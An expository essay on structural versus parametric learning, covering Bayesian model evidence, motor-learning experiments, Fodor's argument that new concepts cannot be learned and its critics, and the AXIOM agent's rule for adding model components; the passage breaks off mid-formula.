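# Structural and parametric learning: can a machine learn new concepts, or only adjust the numbers in a model it already has?

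## What counts as structure and what counts as a parameter

Structural learning and parametric learning are two ways a learner can revise its model of the world. Parametric learning adjusts the numbers inside a model whose parts stay the same. Structural learning changes the parts themselves, by adding, removing, merging or reconnecting them. A forecaster who raises her estimate of the chance of rain on a cloudy day from 30 to 40 percent has learned parametrically. If she comes to think that there are two kinds of cloud and only one brings rain, she has learned structurally. Nearly all of today's AI systems learn by adjusting numbers, which raises the question of whether they can acquire new concepts or only tune the models their designers gave them.

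Engineers have long used the same pair of terms. *Structure learning in action* (Braun, Mehring and Wolpert, 2010), a review of how animals and people learn to learn, describes their use in adaptive control, the branch of engineering that deals with systems whose properties are partly unknown. A controller may contain the right equations for a moving arm and lack only the mass of the object in the hand. Estimating the mass is a parametric problem, for which engineers have standard methods. If the form of the equations is unknown, the problem is structural, and the review reports no standard technique for solving it.

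### Models, parameters and training

Here, a model is a description that gives probabilities to possible observations. Its structure consists of its variables, categories, rules and links. Its parameters are the numbers that learning can adjust while the structure stays fixed.

The smallest useful example has one parameter. In *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, Heckerman (1996) imagines throwing a thumbtack, which lands on either its point or its head. The parameter is the probability that it lands on its point. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a spread of belief over all the values this probability might have. After each throw, the learner multiplies the belief in each value by the probability that value gave to the outcome, then rescales the results to add up to one. The result is the posterior. With a uniform prior, which treats all values as equally likely,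 the probability of another landing on the point after h such landings in N throws is (h + 1)/(N + 2). Eight out of ten gives 9/12, or 0.75, which is slightly below the observed share of 0.8 because the prior still has some influence.

Larger models have too many parameters for exact calculations of this kind, so programmers usually train them by gradient descent. The program measures the model's error on some examples, works out how a tiny change in each parameter would affect that error, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Heckerman describes gradient ascent, which instead adjusts the parameters to make the data more probable, and warns that such methods find only a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves. A large neural network has billions of parameters, called weights, and gradient descent changes them without changing how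 the network's units are connected.

Some models also contain latent variables, which are never observed directly but are inferred from the data, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever and a cough. If the thumbtack may have come from a magic shop, Heckerman adds a latent variable for whether it is weighted towards the point, weighted towards the head, or normal.

### Three changes that are easy to run together

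Braun and colleagues' review uses a small network of air pressure, a barometer and a storm as an example. Barometer readings and storms go together, but once an observer knows the pressure, the reading gives no further help in predicting the storm. That pattern fits a network with one arrow from pressure to barometer and another from pressure to storm. Choosing the arrows is structural learning. The network also needs numbers, such as the chance that the barometer is broken and gives a false reading, which they set at 0.01. Estimating that chance is parametric learning.

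Observation alone does not always show which way the causal arrows point. A chain from barometer to pressure to storm implies the same pattern of correlations as a fork in which pressure causes both the barometer reading and the storm. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) explain why this is true of chains and forks in general in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*. To tell the two apart, someone has to intervene by pushing the needle down by hand and seeing whether a storm follows.

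A learner can change a network like this by revising its numbers, by adding a link between variables it already has, or by adding a new variable or category. Writers often call any of these "learning something new", though they differ greatly. If the barometer ages and its failure rate rises from 1 to 3 percent, an observer who keeps count will revise one number. Now suppose a sailor has records of pressure and storms but thinks storms come at random. When she notices the connection, she adds an arrow between the two. This is a structural change, but she could already think about both pressure and storms.

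A sailor's model might include only barometer readings and storms, with no notion of air pressure. If she posits a hidden cause that both moves the needle and brings the storms, she adds a variable to her model. She can then ask whether this cause varies with altitude or affects other instruments. A concept here means a reusable part of a model that groups cases and supports predictions about new ones. The sailor gains a new concept in the strong sense only when she adds a variable or category.

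Adding a category changes a model's structure, just as adding a variable does. Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020), in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, give the example of a learner who at first believes that all tools are hammers or screwdrivers and later finds that there are wrenches. Structural learning can also shrink a model. A learner might do better to sort animals into fish and birds than into salmon, peacocks and pigeons, if the finer division doesn't help predict anything that matters.

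### How data can favour one structure over another

A learner can nearly always tune a more complicated structure to fit the data at least as well as a simpler one, so the best achievable fit is a poor guide to structure. Bayesian statisticians instead use the model evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability a structure gives to the data after averaging over its possible parameter values, weighted by the prior. A flexible structure has many possible settings, and most of them fit badly, which lowers its average. Ambuehl and colleagues call this effect by its usual name, the Bayesian Occam's razor.

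In logarithms the evidence splits into two terms, which Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, write as

log evidence = accuracy − complexity.

Accuracy is the log probability of the data, averaged over the posterior. Complexity is how far the posterior moved from the prior to reach that fit, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

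Suppose we have 20 observations of two yes/no variables, X and Y. X is "yes" in ten of them, and Y is "yes" in 8 of those ten and in 2 of the ten where X is "no". One structure has no link between X and Y, so Y has the same unknown probability of being "yes" in every case. The other has a link from X to Y, so Y has two unknown probabilities, one for each value of X. All priors are uniform. Both structures treat X the same way, so its contribution cancels when they are compared.

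For a group with a "yes" answers and b "no" answers, the formula in Heckerman's tutorial reduces to a!·b!/(a + b + 1)!. The linked structure has two groups, each with a value of 8!·2!/11! = 1/495, and its evidence is their product, 1/245,025. The unlinked structure has one group with ten of each answer, so its evidence is 10!·10!/21! = 1/3,879,876. The evidence for the linked structure is about 15.8 times as large. If the two structures had equal prior probabilities, the link now has a probability of about 94 percent.

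With a weaker pattern of 6 of 10 and 4 of 10, each group in the linked structure scores 1/2,310. The unlinked structure's score doesn't change, so the ratio falls to about 0.73 and the simpler model now wins narrowly. Splitting the scores into their two terms (in natural logarithms) shows why.

| "Yes" answers for Y | Structure | Accuracy | Complexity | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 and 2 of 10 | link | −10.91 | 1.50 | −12.41 |
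| 8 of 10 and 2 of 10 | no link | −14.33 | 0.84 | −15.17 |
| 6 of 10 and 4 of 10 | link | −14.33 | 1.16 | −15.49 |
| 6 of 10 and 4 of 10 | no link | −14.33 | 0.84 | −15.17 |

The link adds a little complexity, which is justified with the strong pattern because accuracy improves a good deal, but not with the weak one, where accuracy barely improves. Comparing best fits would have missed this, since the linked structure with its parameters at their best values beats the unlinked one in both cases, by 47 to 1 with the strong pattern and 1.5 to 1 with the weak one.

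A ratio of 0.73 does not prove that X and Y are unrelated. With the same proportions in ten times as many cases, 60 of 100 against 40 of 100, the evidence favours the link by about 9.4 to 1. Whether a link exists is a separate question from how strong it is, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005) argue in *Structure and strength in causal induction* that psychologists had confused the two. The standard models of how people judge causes estimated only the strength of a link, assuming that it existed. The strength can be tiny even when the link is beyond doubt. By the simplest measure, the difference that smoking makes to the probability of lung cancer, the figure they cite is about 0.00083.

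Heckerman shows that the evidence for a structure equals the product of the probabilities the structure would have given each case, using only the cases before it. A structure with high evidence is therefore one that would have predicted the cases well as they arrived.

Evidence can also settle the links in larger networks. In one test that Heckerman reports, a learner received 10,000 random cases drawn from a hand-built network for managing ventilators in intensive care. It started with no links, added arrows until the score stopped improving, then deleted arrows until it stopped again. The result was the original network minus one arrow. Such searches can't check every possible network, because the number of possibilities grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Three variables allow 25 different networks without loops, and five allow 29,281.

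The same score can favour adding a new variable. Heckerman analysed a survey of 10,318 Wisconsin high-school seniors that recorded sex, socioeconomic status, IQ, parental encouragement and plans for college. The best networks over these five variables had an arrow from socioeconomic status straight to IQ, which he found suspicious. He then scored networks with a hidden variable near that arrow, giving it between two and six states. Two of these networks tied for the best score, far above any network without a hidden variable. In one, the hidden variable is a common cause of status and IQ, and Heckerman suggests "parent quality" as a possible meaning. In the other, the arrow between the hidden variable and status points the opposite way. The scores therefore supported adding a variable but did not establish what it stood for. They also only ranked candidate networks that Heckerman had proposed.

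Programs can take over some of that work. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, a survey of one family of Bayesian models of the brain, gives the rule for expanding a model, which is to add states only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity. Bayesian model reduction does the reverse, removing or merging parts of a learned model when the simpler version scores better. Da Costa and colleagues expect an agent to update parameters often and structure seldom, because reliable conclusions about structure need much more data.

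### Speed of learning as a sign of structure

Psychologists can't see a model's arrows in a brain, so they have looked for structural learning in behaviour. Braun and colleagues explain the idea with a machine that has a hundred dials. Someone retuning it for a new job could search through all the settings. But someone who has done many related jobs may notice that the right settings always change together, and may add a master dial that turns all hundred dials in that pattern. Building the master dial is structural learning, and turning it is parametric learning. Someone who has the master dial should learn each further related job much faster.

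The psychologist Harry Harlow saw something like this in monkeys in the 1940s. A monkey chose between two objects, one of which always brought a reward, and after each block of trials Harlow introduced a new pair. At first the monkeys needed many trials to learn each pair, but in later blocks they chose correctly on the second trial more than 95 percent of the time. They had apparently learned that one object in each pair is rewarded and the other is not, so they needed only one trial to find out which.

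However, fast learning may also occur because the new task is close to an old one, so the parameters need to change only a little, as when somebody moves from a racing bike to a mountain bike. Braun, Aertsen and colleagues (2009), in *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning*, designed an experiment to distinguish this explanation from structural learning. People reached for targets in a virtual-reality display that rotated the visible position of the hand around the starting point. Over 800 trials, the angle of rotation changed every eight trials, at random between −90° and +90°. The structure (a rotation) stayed fixed while its parameter (the angle) varied. Because the angles averaged zero, a person who learned only the average would have learned no correction.

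One comparison group practised without distortion. The other practised on random mixtures of rotation, shearing and scaling, to which the experimenters added as many rotations of about 60° in either direction as the rotation group had met. If performance depended on closeness to remembered settings, this second group should have done as well as the rotation group. All three groups then faced a constant rotation of +60°, followed by −60° and then +60° again.

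The rotation group adapted to the first +60° block faster than either of the other groups. The mixed group gained nothing from its earlier 60° trials, and its initial aim improved more slowly than that of the group that had never experienced a distortion. Learning one rotation usually makes the opposite one harder to learn, but when the rotation flipped to −60°, the rotation group showed far less of this interference than the other two. Recent memory cannot explain the advantage either, since the angles just before the test averaged −12°, opposite in direction to the first test rotation.

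A further experiment in three dimensions showed a drawback of having a structure. People trained on horizontal rotations adapted quickly to a new horizontal rotation, and people trained on vertical rotations adapted quickly to a new vertical one. When given the other kind, both groups made some of their first corrections along the direction they had trained on, even though there was no error in that direction.

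The 2009 paper attributes the effect to the motor system. To separate conscious aiming from unconscious adjustment, Bond and Taylor (2017), in *Structural Learning in a Visuomotor Adaptation Task Is Explicitly Accessible*, repeated the design and asked half of the participants to say, before each reach, which number on a ring around the display they were aiming at. They counted any difference between the stated aim and the actual movement as unconscious adjustment. In the first eight trials of a new 60° rotation, where perfect compensation is −60°, people trained on rotations reached at about −50° if they reported their aim and −39° if they did not. People without that training reached at −7° and −13°, respectively. The trained group's stated aim averaged −51.5°, which accounts for the whole benefit. Asking for reports did not by itself produce the advantage, since trained people also did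 better when they were not asked. In a second experiment, people trained on changes in the distance the cursor travelled, instead of its direction, did no better on a rotation than people without any training.

Bond and Taylor also express the advantage mathematically. A general linear distortion of the hand's position has four unknown numbers, a, b, c and d. In a rotation, these equal cos θ, sin θ, −sin θ and cos θ, so a person who has grasped that the distortion is a rotation has to find only one angle.

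The 2017 result makes the learning look more like acquiring a rule that people can state than a hidden adjustment of the motor system. It also limits what the experiments can prove about new concepts, because the participants were university students who already knew what a rotation was. They most likely learned that this familiar concept applied to the task, which is closer to drawing a new link than to adding a new variable.

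The method is still a good test for structure if it includes tasks from outside the family. Practice can speed up learning on all tasks, for instance by making all parameters change faster, and Braun and colleagues do not count that as structural. The evidence for structural learning is faster learning on new tasks that share the structure, with little or no gain on other tasks.

### Why the line depends on the level of description

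Whether something counts as structure or as a parameter depends partly on how we describe the learner. A designer could build in the link between X and Y from the start and give it a strength of zero, and the model would make the same predictions as one without the link. Discovering the link would then mean moving that number away from zero. Bayesian model reduction uses this equivalence. The learner fits one large model, then scores smaller ones as versions of it whose priors hold certain parameters fixed.

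The same is true of hidden variables. *Efficient Approximations for the Marginal Likelihood of Incomplete Data* (2013) points out that a network without the hidden variable can encode the same probabilities over the observed variables, as long as it links all of them to one another. But a model of ten yes/no symptoms with one hidden yes/no cause needs 21 parameters, while a model with every possible link between the symptoms and no hidden cause needs 1,023. The two could predict equally well with unlimited data, but with a few hundred cases the smaller model has a great advantage if the hidden cause is real. It also contains a part that other models can reuse.

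Smith and colleagues built an agent whose learning can be described as both structural and parametric. It learns to recognise animals from their features, and its model has spare "slots", hidden states that at first stand for nothing in particular. When the agent meets an animal that none of its existing categories explains, an empty slot takes on that animal's features. An observer sees a new category appear, but the program has only changed some counts in a table, which stays the same size. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents*, from the same line of research, likewise treats parametric and structure learning as the mechanisms and "concept learning" as a psychological description of them.

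A neural network with fixed wiring is an extreme case of a table that never changes size. All its training is parametric at the level of its weights. But it may learn to compute features, which are properties of the input that behave like new variables, and we can detect their effect with the behavioural test, without looking at the weights. Whether to call that structural learning depends on whether we describe the weights or what the network computes with them.

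Some limits remain at every level of description. The designers of the slot-based agent set its maximum number of hidden states before learning begins, and once the slots are full, it cannot add another category. That maximum limits the agent's hypothesis space, which is everything the agent could end up believing, given how it was built. The philosopher Jerry Fodor went much further and concluded from the idea of a fixed hypothesis space that no learner ever learns a new concept.

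## Fodor's argument that no new concept can be learned

Fodor first set out the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975), a book whose main claim is that people think in an inner language with symbols that combine as words do. He revised it for more than thirty years, but its core stayed the same:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what falls under it and test them against evidence.
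2. A learner can test a hypothesis only if it can already express that hypothesis in thought.
3. The correct hypothesis about a concept contains that concept, or something equivalent to it.
4. So the learner could already think with the concept before the learning began.

*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) illustrates this with a common type of experiment. People see objects, some of which are called "daxes", and have to work out that a dax is anything small or red. They can't test that guess without already having the concepts "small", "red" and "or". The evidence makes them more confident in one combination of concepts and less confident in others. Fodor called this belief fixation and denied that it gives anyone a new concept.

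Fodor accepted that a person might get a concept from a blow on the head or from surgery. That wouldn't be learning, because neither is evidence about anything. Hypothesis testing was the only process he knew of in which experience serves as evidence.

### The versions of 1975, 1981 and 2008

The 1975 version of the argument is about expressive power, meaning everything a system can represent by combining its parts. Combining old concepts never adds to that power. Only a new primitive would, which is a concept the learner can't define in terms of its others, and the learner couldn't express such a concept in a hypothesis before having it. Fodor concluded that nobody can learn a language more powerful than the one they already think in. He left it unclear whether building a new combination counts as learning a concept.

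In a 1981 essay, Fodor allowed that people might learn a new concept by combining ones they already have. The combination could start out as a hypothesis and become available to memory and reasoning once the evidence confirmed it. But he argued that few everyday concepts are combinations, because attempts to define ordinary words had nearly all failed. Replacing definitions with typical examples didn't help, because a typical brown thing and a typical cow don't combine into a typical brown cow. If almost every concept that has its own word is primitive, meaning that it isn't built from other concepts, then nobody learns these concepts, not even "carburettor". Experience can only trigger what is already there. Fodor ended the essay by admitting "I am not convinced myself", and Laurence and Margolis (2002) note in *Radical Concept Nativism* that the view has had few supporters.

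Fodor's 2008 book, *LOT 2*, strengthened his argument against learning but weakened his conclusion about innateness, as *Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011) explains. He now held that people can't learn even concepts that combine other concepts. To confirm that certain things are the green or triangular ones, a learner must think "green or triangular", and so must already have the concept. But he no longer inferred that unlearned concepts are innate. He suggested that people learn a stereotype of, say, a dog, and that a purely biological process then takes the brain from the stereotype to the concept, rather as a ball rolls into the nearest hollow.

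Fodor had tried out this version of the argument at a symposium in 2005. The transcript, Niyogi and Snedeker's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), shows how much the argument depends on what it takes to have a concept. Psychologists usually test for a concept by checking whether a person can sort things correctly. For Fodor, having a concept means being able to think about what it stands for, and sorting is only a symptom. The philosopher Andy Clark objected from the audience that the argument works only if grasping a concept has no essential link to being able to do anything. Fodor would not have accepted the behavioural test for structural learning, faster learning on related tasks, as proof of a new concept, because it measures what a learner can do.

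### Why the argument applies to machines

Bayesian updating multiplies prior probabilities, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data. A learner that spreads its belief over the 25 loop-free networks on three variables can become certain of any one of them, but it will never believe in a network with a fourth variable, even one that would have predicted every observation.

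At the symposium, the psychologist Alison Gopnik offered such networks as an answer to Fodor. Some algorithms can infer the existence of an unobserved variable from a pattern of correlations, and she reported that young children make similar inferences. Fodor replied that these methods determine which beliefs are reasonable but assume the concepts used to describe the data. A graph of rhinoceroses that fear mice can have the same shape as a graph of trains that run over people, so the shape can't determine what the graph is about. Fodor had a point, because Heckerman's scores could not show what the hidden variable stood for.

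Training a neural network selects one setting of its weights from those its architecture allows, and doesn't change which settings are possible. Rule and Piantadosi therefore think Fodor's argument applies to neural networks too.

However, a network may not test hypotheses at all. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, points out that Bayesian models require someone to specify the hypothesis space, while neural networks don't. James McClelland, a pioneer of neural-network models of the mind, argued at the symposium that a network's internal units start out random and develop a way of representing the input while the network learns what to do with it, so the concept needn't come first. Fodor answered that turning inputs into outputs is not the same as thinking about something.

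The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky then suggested that the argument was a tautology. If "hypothesis space" means every state in which a learner could end up, then learning can only select from that space. Fodor called this reading "thoroughly wrong". A real hypothesis, he said, has a logical form that determines what would confirm it, and he thought neural networks had no such hypotheses. Smolensky's broad reading covers networks but makes the argument trivially true. Fodor's narrower reading makes it a substantial claim, but then a network that learns by adjusting its weights may be a counterexample to his premise that all learning is hypothesis testing.

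Even the broad reading has some use, though it is a tautology. *Nativism rationalism and empiricism* (2014), a post on a linguistics blog, quotes Noam Chomsky's remark that one should see a tautology's "import". Here the import is that a learner's design limits what it can ever come to believe, so we should ask how wide those limits are.

Sourabh Niyogi, who organised the symposium, traced much of the dispute to an ambiguity in "having" a concept. In his experiment, people dragged blocks around a screen, saw which ones lit up, and read captions containing three invented verbs. Those who worked out that there were four kinds of block obeying three causal laws could tell the verbs apart. Those who thought there was only one kind did no better than chance. Whether this second group lacked the three concepts depends on whether being able in principle to find the right theory counts as having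 them.

Separate terms help distinguish the two senses. A concept is expressible if some combination of the learner's building blocks would amount to it. It is available if the learner has enough time and memory to find and use it.

### Bootstrapping and the half-learned dance

The psychologist Susan Carey agrees with Fodor that babies start with more than sensations. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), she argues that they have innate representations of objects, agents and number. But she thinks children go on to build systems of concepts more powerful than the ones they started with.

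Carey's best-known case is number. Babies can keep track of a few individual objects at a time and roughly compare larger quantities, but neither ability gives them the idea of exactly seven. On her account, children first learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as a list of placeholders, words with little or no meaning. They then match the first few words to small sets they can already track, and notice that each step along the list goes with one more object. They extend this pattern to give "seven" an exact meaning. Carey calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Course notes from the University of Warwick quote her describing the same process in physics students, who learn how force, mass and acceleration are related before they can define any of them.

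The philosopher Georges Rey replied that if children can arrive at number concepts in this way, they must have been able to express them all along, and bootstrapping only brings them into use. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, answered that having a concept in this sense is empty, because it implies that everybody is born with every concept they will ever use. Her answer counts against the claim that children already have the concept of seven in any ordinary sense, but it doesn't prove that the concept was inexpressible before bootstrapping. That depends on which analogies a child can draw, and Rule and Piantadosi observe that Carey doesn't specify them.

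Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, also questions whether children learn the whole numbers by bootstrapping. Bootstrapping needs external symbols, such as words, which young babies don't have, so it can't explain their first concepts. This is one of Carey's reasons for thinking that these concepts are innate.

Margolis and Laurence dispute the charge of circularity in the 2008 version of Fodor's argument. They imagine a dancer learning Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight parts. She repeatedly watches the class and corrects her idea of the sequence until she has only one mistake left. Then she realises that she has to "cast up" before the final turn. At that moment she has all the evidence she needs for the full sequence, but she has not yet put it together in her mind. The evidence came before the concept, so the learning is not circular. This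 refutes the claim that nobody can learn a combination by testing hypotheses. But the dancer already knew all the moves, so the example doesn't address the 1975 argument about expressive power.

### Rule and Piantadosi's reply

Rule and Piantadosi concede more to Fodor about expressive power than most critics do. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. Programming languages such as Python are universal in this sense. Python could express every Python program from the start, and no program written since has increased what it can express, but its designer had not already written all those programs.

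They argue that human minds are universal too, since people can learn to use universal systems and reason about them. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can express every possible concept, and neither learning nor surgery could add to its power. So Fodor was right that, in principle, learning doesn't increase expressive power. But then acquiring a concept can't mean gaining expressive power.

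Real minds also have limited memory. A mind that can combine only five symbols at once cannot form a concept that takes six primitives. If it learns the six primitives as two named groups of three, it can express the concept by combining the two names. Five such names could cover fifteen primitives. Learning the names therefore enlarges the set of concepts the mind can form. Psychologists call this chunking, and libraries of named program parts work in the same way.

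Second, they dispute the 1981 premise that everyday concepts have no internal structure. A concept might consist of parts that are not themselves concepts, just as a text file consists of bits, not smaller text files. Their example is Rule 110, a row of black and white squares in which eight fixed rules set each square's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. With the right starting row, it can carry out any computation, including whatever computation underlies "dachshund". The parts of a concept may have no names in English, which could also explain why definitions keep failing.

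The existence of such a breakdown doesn't show that the mind uses it. We can describe any computation in black and white squares, including one that evolution built into the brain whole. Rule and Piantadosi say it is an open empirical question which primitives the mind uses. They also accept that structure alone does not answer the 2008 version of Fodor's argument, which applies equally to concepts with and without parts.

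Against that version they propose that possession comes in degrees:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c).

T(c) is the total information, in bits, needed to specify the concept c. R(c) is how much of that information the learner must still get from its environment to pick out c. A comparison of word processors illustrates the measure. Each has a keyboard, so all of them can produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. Some also have unlabelled buttons that insert parts of the text, and the user has to press these in the right order.

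| Word processor | Bits the user must supply | Share of the book possessed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | close to 0% |
| One button for each of 4,850 sentences | about 52,400 | about 91% |
| One button for each of 19 chapters | about 57 | about 99.99% |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | almost 100% |

(Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94 percent for the sentence buttons, but they used the natural logarithm there. Bits require the logarithm to base 2.)

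Learning can lower R(c). A Bayesian learner needs −log₂ p bits to pick out a hypothesis with probability p. If evidence raises that probability from 1/1,024 to 1/2, the learner needs 1 bit instead of 10. So what Fodor dismissed as belief fixation is partial acquisition of the concept. The measure can also be negative, because someone used to thinking in Newtonian terms may need more information to grasp relativity than the theory itself contains.

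A hypothesis with a prior of zero has an infinite R(c), and no evidence can lower it. Rule and Piantadosi give the example of the indigo bunting, a bird that learns to navigate by the stars. Its navigation system would never form the concept of a carburettor, however much information it received. The new measure therefore does not change the limit on Bayesian learners.

### What a defender of Fodor can still say

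Fodor had already granted in 1975 that practical limits, such as memory, can keep thoughts out of reach and that learning a natural language can help, but he considered this theoretically uninteresting. A defender could add that the name of a chunk is only an abbreviation. That is a fair defence of the claim about minds with unlimited resources, but it doesn't show that real people and machines never learn concepts, because they may be unable to have certain thoughts without an abbreviation.

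The measure of possession is easier to criticise. According to the formula, a mechanic fully possesses the concept of a carburettor while she is thinking about one, and possesses it slightly less when she thinks about something else. This seems more like a measure of how easily she can call the concept to mind. Rule and Piantadosi accept that possession varies in this way and argue that an all-or-nothing notion is too crude to explain human learning. They may be right, but Fodor was using the all-or-nothing notion, so they have replaced his question without showing that his answer to it was wrong.

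A defender's best answer is that although a universal machine can carry out every computation, it doesn't follow that any of those computations is about dogs. In Fodor's theory, a symbol means "dog" because it is causally connected to actual dogs. Two minds could therefore run the same program and think about different things, as with the rhinoceroses and the trains. Rule and Piantadosi say that their argument works with any theory of content, but their step from "every computation" to "every concept" doesn't work with Fodor's.

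But this answer weakens the defender's case considerably. If a mind needs the right connection to dogs in order to have the concept, it can lack the concept even though it can run every program, and experience can supply the missing connection. At the symposium, Laurence described how this might happen. A child remembers what dogs look like and assumes that they share some hidden nature, and the memory and the assumption together tie a new symbol in the child's mind to dogs. Fodor replied that this would be acquisition but not learning, because the beliefs that make the connection needn't be evidence for anything about the concept. For example, Greeks who believed that stars were holes in the curtain of heaven were still thinking about stars. Laurence then offered to give up the word "learning", as long as Fodor agreed that such concepts are neither innate nor the result of a kick in the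 head. By 2008 Fodor himself held that people acquire concepts by way of stereotypes they have learned, so the remaining dispute was mainly about whether the last step should be called learning.

### When a new concept is worth its cost

Even if learners can add concepts, they need some way to decide when to do it. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, proposes a rule based on compression. The model represents each experience as a list of numbers, or a point in space, and each of the agent's concepts as a direction in that space. Whatever the agent can't describe with its current directions is left over as error. The total cost is

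cost = sum of squared errors + λ × number of directions,

where λ is the price of each direction. The agent adds a new direction only if this lowers the total, a trade-off much like the one in model evidence.

Suppose an agent has one concept, the horizontal direction, and two experiences, (3, 4) and (1, 2). It can describe the 3 and the 1 but not the 4 and the 2, so its squared errors add up to 16 + 4 = 20. Adding a vertical direction would remove these errors. With λ at 15, the total falls from 35 to 30, so the agent adds the direction. With λ at 25, the total would rise from 45 to 50, so the agent keeps its one concept and treats the errors as noise.

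Imagined experiences also count in the model. In one example, a single experience leaves a squared error of 4, which is less than λ. Two imagined copies of it raise the sum to 12, which is enough to justify a new direction. This is questionable, because replaying the same observation adds no evidence about the world, and an agent could justify adding almost any concept by repetition. The paper offers the rule as a standard for rational change, not as a description of how people learn, and it reports no experiments.

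Fodor's defender would also point out that the space containing the agent's concepts never changes. The agent can add only directions that this space already contains, and in the example with two numbers only one is left. The vertical direction was expressible from the start, and it became available to the agent once the errors were large enough to justify adding it.

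## AXIOM, a game player that adds categories as it needs them

A program called AXIOM applies a rule much like Amornbunchornvej's while it plays simple video games. Researchers at the company VERSES and three universities describe it in *AXIOM* (2025). AXIOM starts with no information about which objects a game contains, how they move or what earns points. It learns these things by adding parts to a Bayesian model, without a neural network or gradient descent.

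### Objects, types, motions and interactions

AXIOM's model consists of four mixture models. A mixture model treats data as coming from several sources, called components, each with its own typical values and spread. For example, a mixture of two components, one for women and one for men, fits the heights of adults better than a single bell curve does.

The first mixture finds objects. A frame has 210 × 160 pixels, and AXIOM describes each pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its place on the screen. Each component of the mixture is a patch with a position, a colour, a width and a height, and AXIOM assigns each pixel to the patch that fits it best. For every object it finds, AXIOM keeps ten numbers: its position, velocity, colour, width and height, and a count of how long it has been out of sight.

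The second mixture sorts objects into types by colour, width and height. Two red cars of the same size belong to one type, so whatever AXIOM learns about one applies to the other.

Each component of the third mixture is a motion, such as "ball in free flight" or "paddle moving left". A motion is a linear rule that computes an object's next state from its current one, and all objects share the same set of motions. AXIOM never adjusts a motion after adding it, so this mixture learns only by adding new ones.

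The fourth mixture covers interactions and determines when each motion applies. Each component describes a kind of situation by an object's position, speed and type, the type and distance of the nearest other object, and the player's last action. It also records the reward and the motion that followed. In a game like Pong, one component might link a ball touching the paddle to the motion of flying back.

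To choose an action, AXIOM simulates 512 action sequences, each 32 steps long. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward, plus a bonus for the new information it should provide about interactions. AXIOM then takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence and plans again.

### The rule for adding a component

All four mixtures grow by the same rule. When an observation y arrives, AXIOM computes a score for each existing component, which is the log probability the component gives to y, averaged over what AXIOM still doesn't know about that component. It compares the best score with a threshold:

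threshold = log p₀(y) + log α.

Here p₀(y) is the probability that a component with no data yet would give to y. The designers choose α, which controls how readily the model adds components. If the best score reaches the threshold, AXIOM assigns the observation to the component with that score. If not, it creates a new component for the observation, unless the mixture is already full. After this structural decision, AXIOM makes a parametric update, adjusting the numbers of the component that received the observation.

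Suppose a mixture has one component, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we treat those two numbers as known. An empty component predicts a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and α is 0.1. The log density of a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s is

−0.92 − ln s − (y − m)²/(2s²).

An observation of 2 scores −0.92 − 0 − 2 = −2.9 under the old component and −0.92 − 2.30 − 0.02 = −3.24 under the empty one. Adding ln 0.1 (−2.30) to the empty component's score gives a threshold of −5.5.

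| Observation | Score under the old component | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.9 | −5.5 | joins the old component |
| 5 | −13.4 | −5.6 | starts a new component |

The switch happens at a distance of about 3.05 from the mean. Raising α to 1 reduces that distance to 2.16, and lowering α to 0.001 increases it to 4.31.

This rule is faster than comparing the model evidence of whole structures because it checks one observation at a time, but it makes mistakes for the same reason. About one in 440 observations that really come from the old component will fall more than 3.05 from its mean, and the first of these will start a spurious component. A program that adds components this way therefore needs a way to remove the spurious ones.

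The appendix to *AXIOM* gives a simpler version of the rule, and the published settings match it. Each mixture has a fixed threshold that doesn't depend on p₀. AXIOM finds the data point that its components explain worst, builds a new component around it if the point's score is below the threshold, and checks again, up to ten times.

### Spare slots and Bayesian model reduction

The idea behind AXIOM's empty component goes back to the simulations of Smith and colleagues, whose agent had spare slots for animals it had not yet met. The animals differed in three ways (large or small, grey or colourful, wings or gills). A blank slot predicts every feature with equal probability, so it gives each of the eight combinations a probability of 1/8, or 0.125. If a known category predicts each of its animal's features with a probability of 0.95, it gives that animal a probability of 0.86, but gives only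 0.045 to an animal that differs in one feature. The blank slot gives this second animal a higher probability, so it begins to take on the animal's features.

An agent that already knew seven of the animals learned to name the eighth correctly every time after about 50 exposures, without being told which animal it was looking at. Starting with no categories was harder, and after 2,000 observations the agent named 81 percent of animals correctly on average. An agent that could already tell birds from fish did better, reaching 93 to 98 percent in seven runs out of eight. In the remaining run it failed to separate pigeons from parakeets and learned a single category of small birds.

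Smith and colleagues combined this growth with Bayesian model reduction, a method for finding parts the model doesn't need. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) distinguishes ordinary parametric learning, which changes the posterior over a model's parameters, from model selection, which changes the prior. To test whether a category is needed, the program calculates how probable the data would have been if the prior had almost ruled that category out.

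When the parameters are counts, the answer takes one line. Let a be the counts the model started with, a′ the counts after learning, and ã the starting counts of the simpler model. Then

evidence for the simpler model ÷ evidence for the full model = B(a) · B(a′ + ã − a) / [B(a′) · B(ã)],

where B is the multivariate beta function, the product of the gamma functions of the counts divided by the gamma function of their sum.

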